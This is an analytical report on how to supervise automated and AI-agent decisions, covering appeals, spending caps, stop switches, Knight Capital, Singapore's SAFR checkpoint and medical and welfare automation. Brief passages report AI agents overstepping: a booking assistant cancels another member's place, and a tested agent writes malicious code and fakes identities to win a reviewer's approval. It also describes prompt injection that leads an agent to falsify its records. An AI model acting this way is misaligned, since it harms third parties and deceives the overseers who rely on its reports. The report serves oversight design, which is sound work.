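Appeals let the people affected by decisions choose which ones are reviewed. The largest dataset on appeals comes from online platforms, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest decisions about their posts and accounts and requires platforms to publish the results. In about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

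The share of decisions reversed after a complaint varies widely between companies. Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal analysis of the official reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN. These are the platforms' own figures, and Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without giving any outcomes. A high rate can mean that the original decisions were bad, that the company grants appeals generously, or that people sent in new evidence, such as a missing safety certificate for a product.

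None of these percentages is the error rate of all decisions, because people mostly contest the ones they think are wrong. Users left the great majority of TikTok's actions uncontested in that half-year, when it decided 15.4 million complaints. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that TikTok's report for the same period listed 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms. Complaints amounted to about 6% of that total. But TikTok's entries in the EU's public database showed only 169.2 million such actions, which would make the share 9%.

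Successful appeals can still give a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues show that if a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence and by the original standard, that removal was wrong by the platform's own rules. Counting these reversals therefore gives a minimum even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. In the paper's example, a platform makes a million removals, aims for at most 3% of them to be wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. Since 4.7% is more than 3%, the platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or favours. Reversing only 10,000 would not show that it had met the target, because the removals that nobody appealed might contain any number of errors.

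Real data are harder to interpret. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Trujillo and colleagues list TikTok's own precision figure for its automated moderation in the EU as 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of removals were wrong. The two figures cover different territories and periods, and some reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter, so the gap is only a reason to investigate. Agarwal and colleagues add that the DSA doesn't require platforms to set an error target in advance, so outsiders usually have no target to compare reversals with. A platform could also lower its reversal count by granting fewer appeals.

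The DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The volume of complaints makes this demanding but possible. If TikTok's staff spent three minutes on each of the 15.4 million complaints, TikTok would need about 1,170 people, assuming six productive hours a day and 110 working days in the half-year. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) implies that TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU at the time, so complaints would occupy roughly a third of them. Spending three minutes on each of the 258.7 million original actions would take almost 20,000 people.

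Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body, though very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, and 85.5% of those decided went against the platform. This high rate may largely reflect missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of these bodies, covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In nearly 7,400 of them, the centre found for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. Where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including the defaults, 88% of the centre's decisions went against platforms.

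Appeals Centre Europe also hears from people who reported a post that the platform then left up. It overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, compared with 52% of decisions to remove it. Such complaints expose errors that the person who posted the content would never report. Lenders have no real equivalent, because a customer who is wrongly given a loan is unlikely to complain, and nobody else knows about it.

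### How selection fails

The most dangerous errors for a selection rule are those the software makes confidently. Suppose the software reads a payslip that a colleague has filed under the wrong customer's name. The scan is clear, the salary is ordinary and the loan is small, so the case doesn't look uncertain, novel or important. Lowering the threshold for review a little wouldn't help, because the software may be more confident about this case than about most of its correct decisions.

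Fraudsters can produce such cases on purpose. If they learn that a bank reviews every transfer above £5,000, they can send £4,900. The bank can keep its threshold secret or vary it, but it still needs to sample payments below the threshold. A separate check on an agent's next action, however confident the agent is, can also stop some of these errors.

*Drift* is a change in the world that makes an old rule less accurate. In the earlier example, 5,000 reviewed cases held 600 of the 1,000 errors. Suppose a new scam adds 500 errors, all with low risk scores. The reviewers' queue now holds only 40% of the errors, and with the better reviewers, the final error rate rises from 0.62% to 1.12%. A bank that monitors only the queue would see nothing unusual, because the number of frauds in it and the detection rate stay the same. A random sample of 1,000 unescalated decisions a day would contain about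 nine errors on average instead of four. One day's count might not be enough to confirm the increase, but a week's total of about 66 instead of 29 would be.

Errors are harder to measure when the people affected do not appeal. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 1,000 customers in each of two groups, and 20% of those in the first group complain but only 5% in the second. The bank receives 200 complaints from the first group and 50 from the second, and may conclude that the second group has hardly any problem. Agarwal and colleagues accept that appeals therefore protect people unevenly, and they warn against using appeal counts as evidence that a system treats groups fairly.

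The appeal process itself keeps some people from appealing. In October 2025, EU Reporter (2025) reported the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta had failed to give Facebook and Instagram users an effective way to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms also impose suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Maynard counts 1.65 million of these in half a year, nearly all at YouTube. Many of those complaints may well have been spam, but a user with a good case could reasonably hesitate after hearing of the penalty. People who don't understand the notice, or don't expect to be believed, will seldom contest a decision, even if the law gives everyone the same right to do so. A bank can find some of these cases by phoning a random sample of refused customers who never complained.

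## Supervising the process instead of each decision

A bank with 84 reviewers and a million decisions a day lets about 990,000 of them take effect unread, even if its rule for selecting which ones to review works well. It has to protect the customers affected by those decisions by supervising the process. Nobody needs to spot each mistake, as long as the bank limits how much harm a mistake can do before a person or a system stops it.

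Suppose the bank lets an AI agent refund disputed fees. Three numbers determine the most it can wrongly pay out:

largest wrongful payout = highest refund × refunds per minute × minutes until the agent stops

If the agent can make 40 refunds of up to £50 each minute, a fault can cost £2,000 a minute. If an employee checks a dashboard once an hour and needs another 15 minutes to get the agent switched off, the total could reach £150,000. A daily cap of £60,000 would stop the agent after 30 minutes, even if nobody at the bank knew what the fault was. If the bank can then recover 80% of the money, it loses £12,000.

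### The parts and who runs them

| Part | Who does it | How fast it must work |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | The manager who owns the system, with compliance staff | Before launch, and again before the agent gets a new task |
| Limits on amount and rate | Risk managers set them and software enforces them | At once, on every action |
| Check before execution | Software that the agent does not control | Within the time the product allows, often well under a second |
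| Records | Software writes them, and auditors and complaints staff read them | Written as the agent acts, readable the same day |
| Monitoring of aggregates | Software raises alarms and an employee on duty answers them | Seconds or minutes for large losses, weeks for subtle faults |
| Stop switch | Software, or any employee on duty | Seconds |
| Reversal | Operations staff | Before the money leaves the bank's reach or the customer suffers a further loss |

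The mandate states what the agent may do and for whom. Thoughtworks' *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority* recommends tying each agent to a legal principal, a business purpose, an owner, a budget, a class of counterparties and an expiry date. The refund agent's mandate might allow it to refund fees of up to £50 to personal customers, only to the account that paid the fee, until the end of March. Writing a mandate is harder than it looks, because experienced employees know when to make an exception to a rule and may never have told anyone.

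People also have to agree on what the mandate covers. Certavixx Technologies objects to governing loosely defined "AI use cases" in its reply to a consultation on AI by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. Certavixx would govern the whole arrangement, including the model, its memory, tools and permissions, and the points where people decide. Otherwise, one bank might reapprove an agent after connecting it to a new payment tool, while another treated the same change as routine.

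Limits work only if the system that receives the agent's request enforces them. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. It could not undo the cancellation. The gym presumably never meant members to cancel each other's places, but its software let them. A bank makes the same mistake if its refund screen refuses amounts above £50 but the payment system behind it accepts them.

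Limits can also be too tight. After an outage, thousands of customers may deserve refunds on the same afternoon, and the daily cap will stop the agent from issuing them all. Someone then has to be available to check whether the surge is genuine and, if it is, raise the cap.

The check before execution compares each proposed action with the mandate and the limits. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, explains that testing before launch may not be enough because an agent's behaviour may take shape only as it runs. An agent that was sound when the bank approved it can therefore still take an unauthorised action weeks later.

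Records let people reconstruct an agent's action. They should show the data the agent retrieved, the tools it used and who gave it authority. An agent can also explain its reasons in writing, but Thoughtworks warns that a model's explanation may not describe what caused the action.

Monitoring finds faults that don't break any limit. If the refund agent wrongly refuses everybody, it pays out nothing, so no cap on amount or rate will stop it. Suppose it normally grants 70% of about 500 requests an hour. Chance typically moves that share by about two percentage points, so a fall to 60% in one hour almost certainly means something has changed. A fault that wrongly refuses one customer in 200 lowers the share by only half a point. At 6,000 requests a day, a drop that small would take almost two weeks to stand out from chance, even if nothing else changed.

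Designers who add a stop switch also need to plan for the work it interrupts. If an agent stops after debiting one account but before crediting another, a customer is missing money. JPMorgan Chase says agents should, where appropriate, be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand over to a person or another process. Actions are easiest to reverse if designers plan for it in advance, for example by holding refunds for an hour before releasing them, though customers with valid claims must then wait an hour too.

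### What trading firms must have in place

Algorithmic trading is the oldest large-scale example of process supervision. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time an employee needs to read one, so regulators wrote rules for the systems that send the orders.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what they must do:

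- They must prevent orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a preset credit or capital threshold.
- They must block orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- They must keep a written description of the controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year.
- The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

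The thresholds have to work before an order reaches the market, because a completed trade binds a stranger on the other side.

The EU's rules add an explicit stop function. Under the technical standards for MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the right orders without stopping everything. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. A throttle must also disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

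The stop function cancels unexecuted orders but does not reverse completed trades. It therefore limits how long a loss can grow, and the firm still has to sell whatever it bought by mistake or buy back whatever it sold.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

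In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million.

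Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up soon after the opening. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms and depended entirely on someone watching it. It also did not display the limits beside the positions, and it fell behind when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to repair it while it kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

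### Which controls would have bounded the loss

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation or acting on the emails could have prevented the whole event. The figures in the SEC's order allow a rough estimate of how much the other controls could have limited the loss. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or $148 million a minute, and lost about 7 cents on each dollar. The table's estimates are based on the assumption that the positions grew evenly and that smaller ones would have lost the same proportion.

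| Control | When it would have acted | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it | At the first surplus order | Close to nothing |
| Blocking orders once the account holding the positions passed its $2 million limit | After about a second | $140,000 |
| Blocking orders at a firm-wide threshold of, say, $100 million | After about 40 seconds | $7 million |
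| Disconnecting the router by hand after five minutes | After five minutes | $51 million |
| What Knight had | After about 45 minutes | Over $460 million |

Knight had set the $2 million limit in the second row, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. It had the technology to do so, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they lost too much. The estimates are probably too precise, because orders already on their way would have carried the positions past any threshold, but the differences between the rows are so large that this hardly matters.

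Rule 15c3-5 had already applied to Knight for about a year. In its own assessment, the firm concluded that it complied, largely by listing its controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

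### A checkpoint for AI agents in Singapore

Trading controls suit orders with a price and a quantity, but an AI agent might also change an address, approve a loan or file a report, and two agents may do the same task differently. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

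Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not signal that either will follow. But Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) advises firms to expect questions about SAFR in inspections, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its supervision. MAS is separately finalising AI risk guidelines that cover agents.

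Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) describes the checkpoint's four components. They all work on a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Suppose, for example, that a furniture maker has authorised its bank's agent to pay approved suppliers up to S$10,000 per payment and S$40,000 a day. The agent proposes to pay a timber supplier S$8,400.

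1. The agent fills in the envelope. It gives the amount and the receiving account, the reason (an invoice due on Friday) and the evidence (the invoice and the matching purchase order). It also lists the data it retrieved and the checks it made.
2. The *agent identity* component compares the agent with its entry in a register. Nothing else happens until this succeeds.
3. The *controls repository*, the bank's rulebook, supplies the rules for this payment. They come from the customer's mandate, the bank's policies, the terms of the product and the law.
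4. The *disposition engine* tests the payment against the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: auto-execute, observe, escalate or deny.
5. The *audit log* records the decision in a form that nobody can later alter without leaving a trace.

If the supplier's account is the one the company has paid for years, the engine allows the payment. If the amount is a little higher than usual for this supplier, the engine might return "observe", which sends the payment and marks it for closer monitoring. A payment of S$18,400 exceeds the mandate, so the engine denies it.

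Suppose instead that the invoice lists a new bank account. That could be fraud, and the company may never get the money back, so the engine escalates the payment to an employee. The employee sees the envelope, calls the supplier on a number already on file, and approves or refuses the payment.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists the five factors that determine how cautious the engine should be: whether the action is reversible, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Each bank chooses its own thresholds. Some rules, such as a limit on total exposure, give a definite answer, while others, such as tests of how good the evidence is, often give only a probability. The checkpoint can therefore make mistakes, and a bank has to measure them as it would a reviewer's.

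The white paper also criticises current escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline or audit record. Knight's 97 emails fit this description well. SAFR's log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, its basis and the time spent at each stage. A bank could use those times to find escalations that sat unanswered or that someone approved in two seconds.

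The payment an agent makes also has to match the one the employee approved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* recommends binding each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that if the agent later changes the account number, the approval no longer counts.

The envelope's main weakness is that the agent fills it in. An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice that lead the agent to record checks it never made, and the false record might contain no inconsistencies. Boksic, who reports that the white paper acknowledges this problem, proposes comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests. His company sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound. If the agent reports that it retrieved a purchase order, the purchasing system's log should show the request.

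How a bank connects its agents also matters. According to Fintech News Singapore, an agent can produce the record itself, or a gateway can intercept its outgoing requests. A gateway at least captures the actual payment instruction, regardless of what the agent reports about it.

Charltons Quantum compares the checkpoint to a machine-speed version of "four-eyes" approval, the old banking practice of having a second person confirm a transaction. This slightly overstates what the software can do, because a second employee may notice something odd that no rule mentions, while the checkpoint can test only what somebody has thought to include. Companies have tried SAFR on routine payments and treasury work, which shows that they can build such a checkpoint but not how many wrong payments it stops.

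### How users move from approving to interrupting

Some users shift to process supervision without being told to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which lets users switch off its permission prompts. New users automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

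Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next). Users can approve actions automatically and still pay attention to what the agent does. A user who approves each action individually can object at the next prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to object before the agent finishes.

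The change is encouraging compared with the approval fatigue described earlier, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. Users may interrupt because they spotted a mistake or because they remembered something to add. People who kept using the agent for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start. Programmers can usually restore the previous version of a file, so it is reasonable for them to let an agent proceed and correct it later. A bank employee who interrupts a payment agent too late may be unable to reverse the payment.

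### AI systems that review other AI systems

A second AI system can read every decision, which no affordable team of people can do. Suppose again that 1,000 of the bank's million daily decisions are wrong. An AI checker that flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones would flag 900 errors and 9,990 correct decisions. Reviewing all of those at three minutes each would take 91 people, and the bank has 84 reviewers. Working at full capacity, the 84 would see about 830 errors a day, compared with about ten in a random sample of the same size.

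The benefit shrinks if both systems make the same mistakes. They may have learned from similar data, or they may rely on the same faulty customer record or follow the same malicious instruction in a document. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors come from a cause that also affects the checker, so it flags none of them. It still flags 90% of the other 800, which lets 280 errors through in total. A second checker with the same blind spot, but otherwise independent, would reduce that to 208, and even ten such checkers would miss the 200 shared errors.

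A bank that assumed its two checkers were fully independent would expect them to miss only ten errors out of 1,000. The actual number would be about 20 times higher, and the missed errors would look especially safe because both checkers had agreed.

Giving a checker different evidence therefore helps more than adding more checkers. A system that compares the salary on an application with payments into the applicant's account can find an error that ten systems reading the same payslip would miss. Sometimes a simple rule is a better checker than an AI model. If a one-line rule blocks any refund larger than the original fee, a persuasive document can't get around it. People still need to read a random sample of the decisions that every checker passed, because nothing else would reveal the errors that all the checkers share.

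### Failures that nobody foresaw

Critics of process supervision can point out that somebody has to think of a limit before it can stop anything. In October 2011, for example, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system's hours, changing when it stopped quoting and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had only tried to keep that exact problem from recurring, and ten months later a different system failed for a different reason.

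AI agents add to the list of possible failures. SC Media reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and made up online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. No real harm resulted, but few people writing rules for agents would have thought to forbid this behaviour.

The best way to handle failures nobody foresaw is to limit consequences as well as causes. A working cap on Knight's positions would have stopped the trading without anyone having to foresee that Power Peg would run again, and it would have worked just as well against a typing error or a hacker. Permissions can work the same way. A bank that lists the few actions its agent may take, and makes all others technically impossible, doesn't need to imagine every bad action. An agent that can only send refunds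 to the account that paid the fee cannot pay a fraudster's account, however convincing the fraudster's message is.

This reply is weaker for harms that are hard to count. Thoughtworks notes that ten purchases, each within an agent's permission, may together leave a company dependent on one supplier. Neither a spending cap nor a separate check of each purchase would reveal that. Somebody has to foresee the kind of harm, though not necessarily its cause, and decide to measure it.

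The other part of the objection is that process supervision just gives people a duller job, the uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people did badly. Knight's staff saw the position growing but couldn't quickly tell what it was or where it came from.

A bank can have software do most of the monitoring and raise alarms, but it also needs to limit the number of alarms. Suppose software checks 200 measures every hour and raises an alarm whenever one differs from its average by more than three standard deviations. Even if nothing is wrong, chance will produce about 13 alarms a day, assuming each measure follows a normal distribution. An employee who has investigated a few hundred false alarms will probably overlook the next one, much as Knight's staff overlooked their emails.

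The bank can reserve automatic stops for the few measures where a delay would be very costly, such as money leaving the bank, and collect minor anomalies in a daily report. It can also run drills in which somebody has to stop the agent and switch customers to the fallback process. A drill shows how many minutes this actually takes, which the bank needs to know to estimate its largest loss.

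## When decisions without individual review are accepted

Caps and stop switches limit the damage from decisions that nobody reviews, but an operator or an authority, such as a bank or a medical regulator, first has to permit such decisions. This section calls that permission acceptance. It is separate from public approval, and it can be unjustified, as it was when Australia's government permitted Robodebt, the welfare-debt scheme described earlier.

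Seven conditions could plausibly justify letting decisions run without a person on each one:

- Somebody has measured the system's performance against the human alternative.
- The loss from a wrong decision is limited and reversible.
- Errors show quickly.
- The task is narrow and stable.
- A named party pays for mistakes.
- The affected person can reach a human.
- The operator releases the system in stages.

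### Card payments and mortgages

Banks let software refuse card payments partly because no employee could act within milliseconds. The software's mistakes are also easy to manage. A cardholder whose honest purchase fails finds out at once and can usually pay another way or call the bank. A fraud that the software misses appears on the statement, and British banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments. But a customer who misses a train because of a wrong refusal usually gets no compensation, so the bank pays for only one of the two kinds of error. The task is also unstable, because fraudsters change their methods.

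Automated mortgage underwriting spread in the United States from 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders, introduced their systems. A lender enters the applicant's income, debts and credit history, and details of the property. The software estimates the risk of default and either accepts that risk or refers the application to a human underwriter. The lender's staff still verify documents, so only the judgement of risk goes without individual review.

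In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn compared Freddie Mac's system with human underwriters on the same loans, which the company had bought under a programme for lower-income borrowers. The software would have approved about 87% of the loans and the underwriters about 52%, and the software predicted defaults better. Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result. But because lenders had already made all the loans, the researchers could see what happened to those the underwriters would have refused, which is rarely possible.

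Mortgage errors can take years to appear. The companies accepted this delay and put much of the cost of bad data on lenders, who may have to buy back a loan if the application was wrong. Lenders must also recheck a sample of their closed loans. These arrangements could not protect anyone from the nationwide fall in house prices after 2006. Data from earlier years held few examples of such a fall, and human underwriters had no better evidence, so the crash doesn't show that individual review would have helped.

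### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

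The FDA relied on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The software detected 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, as judged by expert graders with more detailed images. If 200 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the software refers 175 of them, misses 25, and also refers 84 of the other 800. A specialist sees everyone it refers, so it makes the final decision alone only for the 741 patients it clears, and about 3.4% of those clearances are wrong. A wrongly cleared patient notices nothing, and the main protection is the next yearly test.

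Whether a 13% miss rate is acceptable depends on what would have happened without the software. Many people with diabetes skip the yearly visit to a specialist. In a randomised trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, all the young patients offered the automated test during a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist as usual. At those completion rates, software that detects 87% of cases would find far more disease than a doctor who detects every case.

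The FDA has since cleared two competing systems, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In 2024 it also cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. The maker of IDx-DR has said it carries malpractice insurance for the test, so a patient harmed by a wrong result can seek compensation from someone other than the clinic.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that could let software renew prescriptions without a doctor reading each request. The company Doctronic offers renewals of about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

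The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests, and then either approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

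1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals by itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Some early coverage, including Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, described a stricter first phase that covered 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The state later adopted a similar rule. Under the revised terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines can leave phase one only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

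The revision matters because the list runs from vitamins to blood thinners. If 2% of the first 250 patients had asked for blood thinners, physicians would have checked only five of those renewals before the software began sending them on its own. Even 250 renewals per group could easily miss rare dangers. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there is only a 22% chance that 250 renewals include such a mistake.

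Utah has permitted Doctronic to progress to renewing prescriptions without individual review, but so far it has not done so. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) gave as the main reason that a physician still reviewed every renewal. Physicians still had to approve each one in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The agreement's first 12-month term was due to end around 24 October, a year after the last party signed, and the state's AI office said the pilot would continue only if the office decided to extend it.

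Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. That figure is biased in the software's favor, because second physicians reviewed only the disagreements and might have objected to some of the renewals that the first physician approved.

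The reviewers' agreement with the software is also limited evidence, because they were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way to notice. The state has started an independent review. Its earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

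The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought that 31% of these referrals, or about nine in every 100 requests, were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. More approvals could help patients, but changing the approval threshold makes the earlier results less informative about the software in use. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar, raised a related concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she warned that vendors may be able to change an accepted system substantially without the scrutiny it got at first.

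The fairest comparison is with how doctors renew prescriptions now. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew them without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly considers what information doctors normally have when it discusses whether the software should need a patient's full health record. If a clinic renews blood-pressure tablets after a brief look at the file, it would be odd to require a full examination only from software. But the pilot has so far compared the software with physicians who read its notes, which doesn't show whether the software's patients do better or worse than patients who get ordinary renewals.

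Responsibility is less clear than the state suggests. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, injured patients keep their legal remedies, and companies in the programme must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves. The state's AI office says the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians have not changed. Under the Doctronic agreement, however, the licensing division will not take action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, if the physician doesn't deal directly with the patient. This seems fair to physicians who never saw the case, but it means the name on the prescription gives patients little protection, and they must rely mainly on the company's liability and insurance.

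Other Utah pilots have firmer thresholds. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with clinicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both thresholds, though the two companies may count agreement differently. Doctronic's signed agreement uses how often it matches physicians as a benchmark but sets no required rate.

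A third company, Nolla Health, began offering first-time prescriptions for acne in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, weekly after the fact for the next 400, and then at least 10% a month. Starting a treatment is a bigger decision than renewing one, but the pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Ranking the two pilots by how much judgement each task needs would be misleading, because a wrong acne cream is easier to correct than a wrong heart drug.

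### Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Robodebt had seemed well suited to automation because it applied one narrow calculation to a very large number of cases.

The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$2,600, when she actually owes nothing.

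Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch normally looked for payslips or contacted the employer, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The online system introduced in 2016 took staff out of most of this work, and the department was soon sending up to 20,000 letters a week. People who didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, could receive a debt based on the average. They now had to prove that they owed nothing, a change from the earlier process in which the department gathered the evidence for a debt.

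Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law. From 2017 a tribunal member set aside several debts for that reason, but the department did not appeal to the level where rulings became public, and it kept using the method. The government did not concede in court that such a debt was invalid until November 2019. The Federal Court later found that the unlawful debts totalled about A$1.76 billion and had been claimed from some 433,000 people. The government could refund the money, but the commission also heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

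Putting an employee back on every case would not have been enough, because an employee who applied the same average would have confirmed the same false debt. The earlier checks were valuable because staff collected evidence the software didn't have.

### Which conditions are necessary

| Condition | Card-fraud blocking | Mortgage underwriting | Eye test | Doctronic renewals | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
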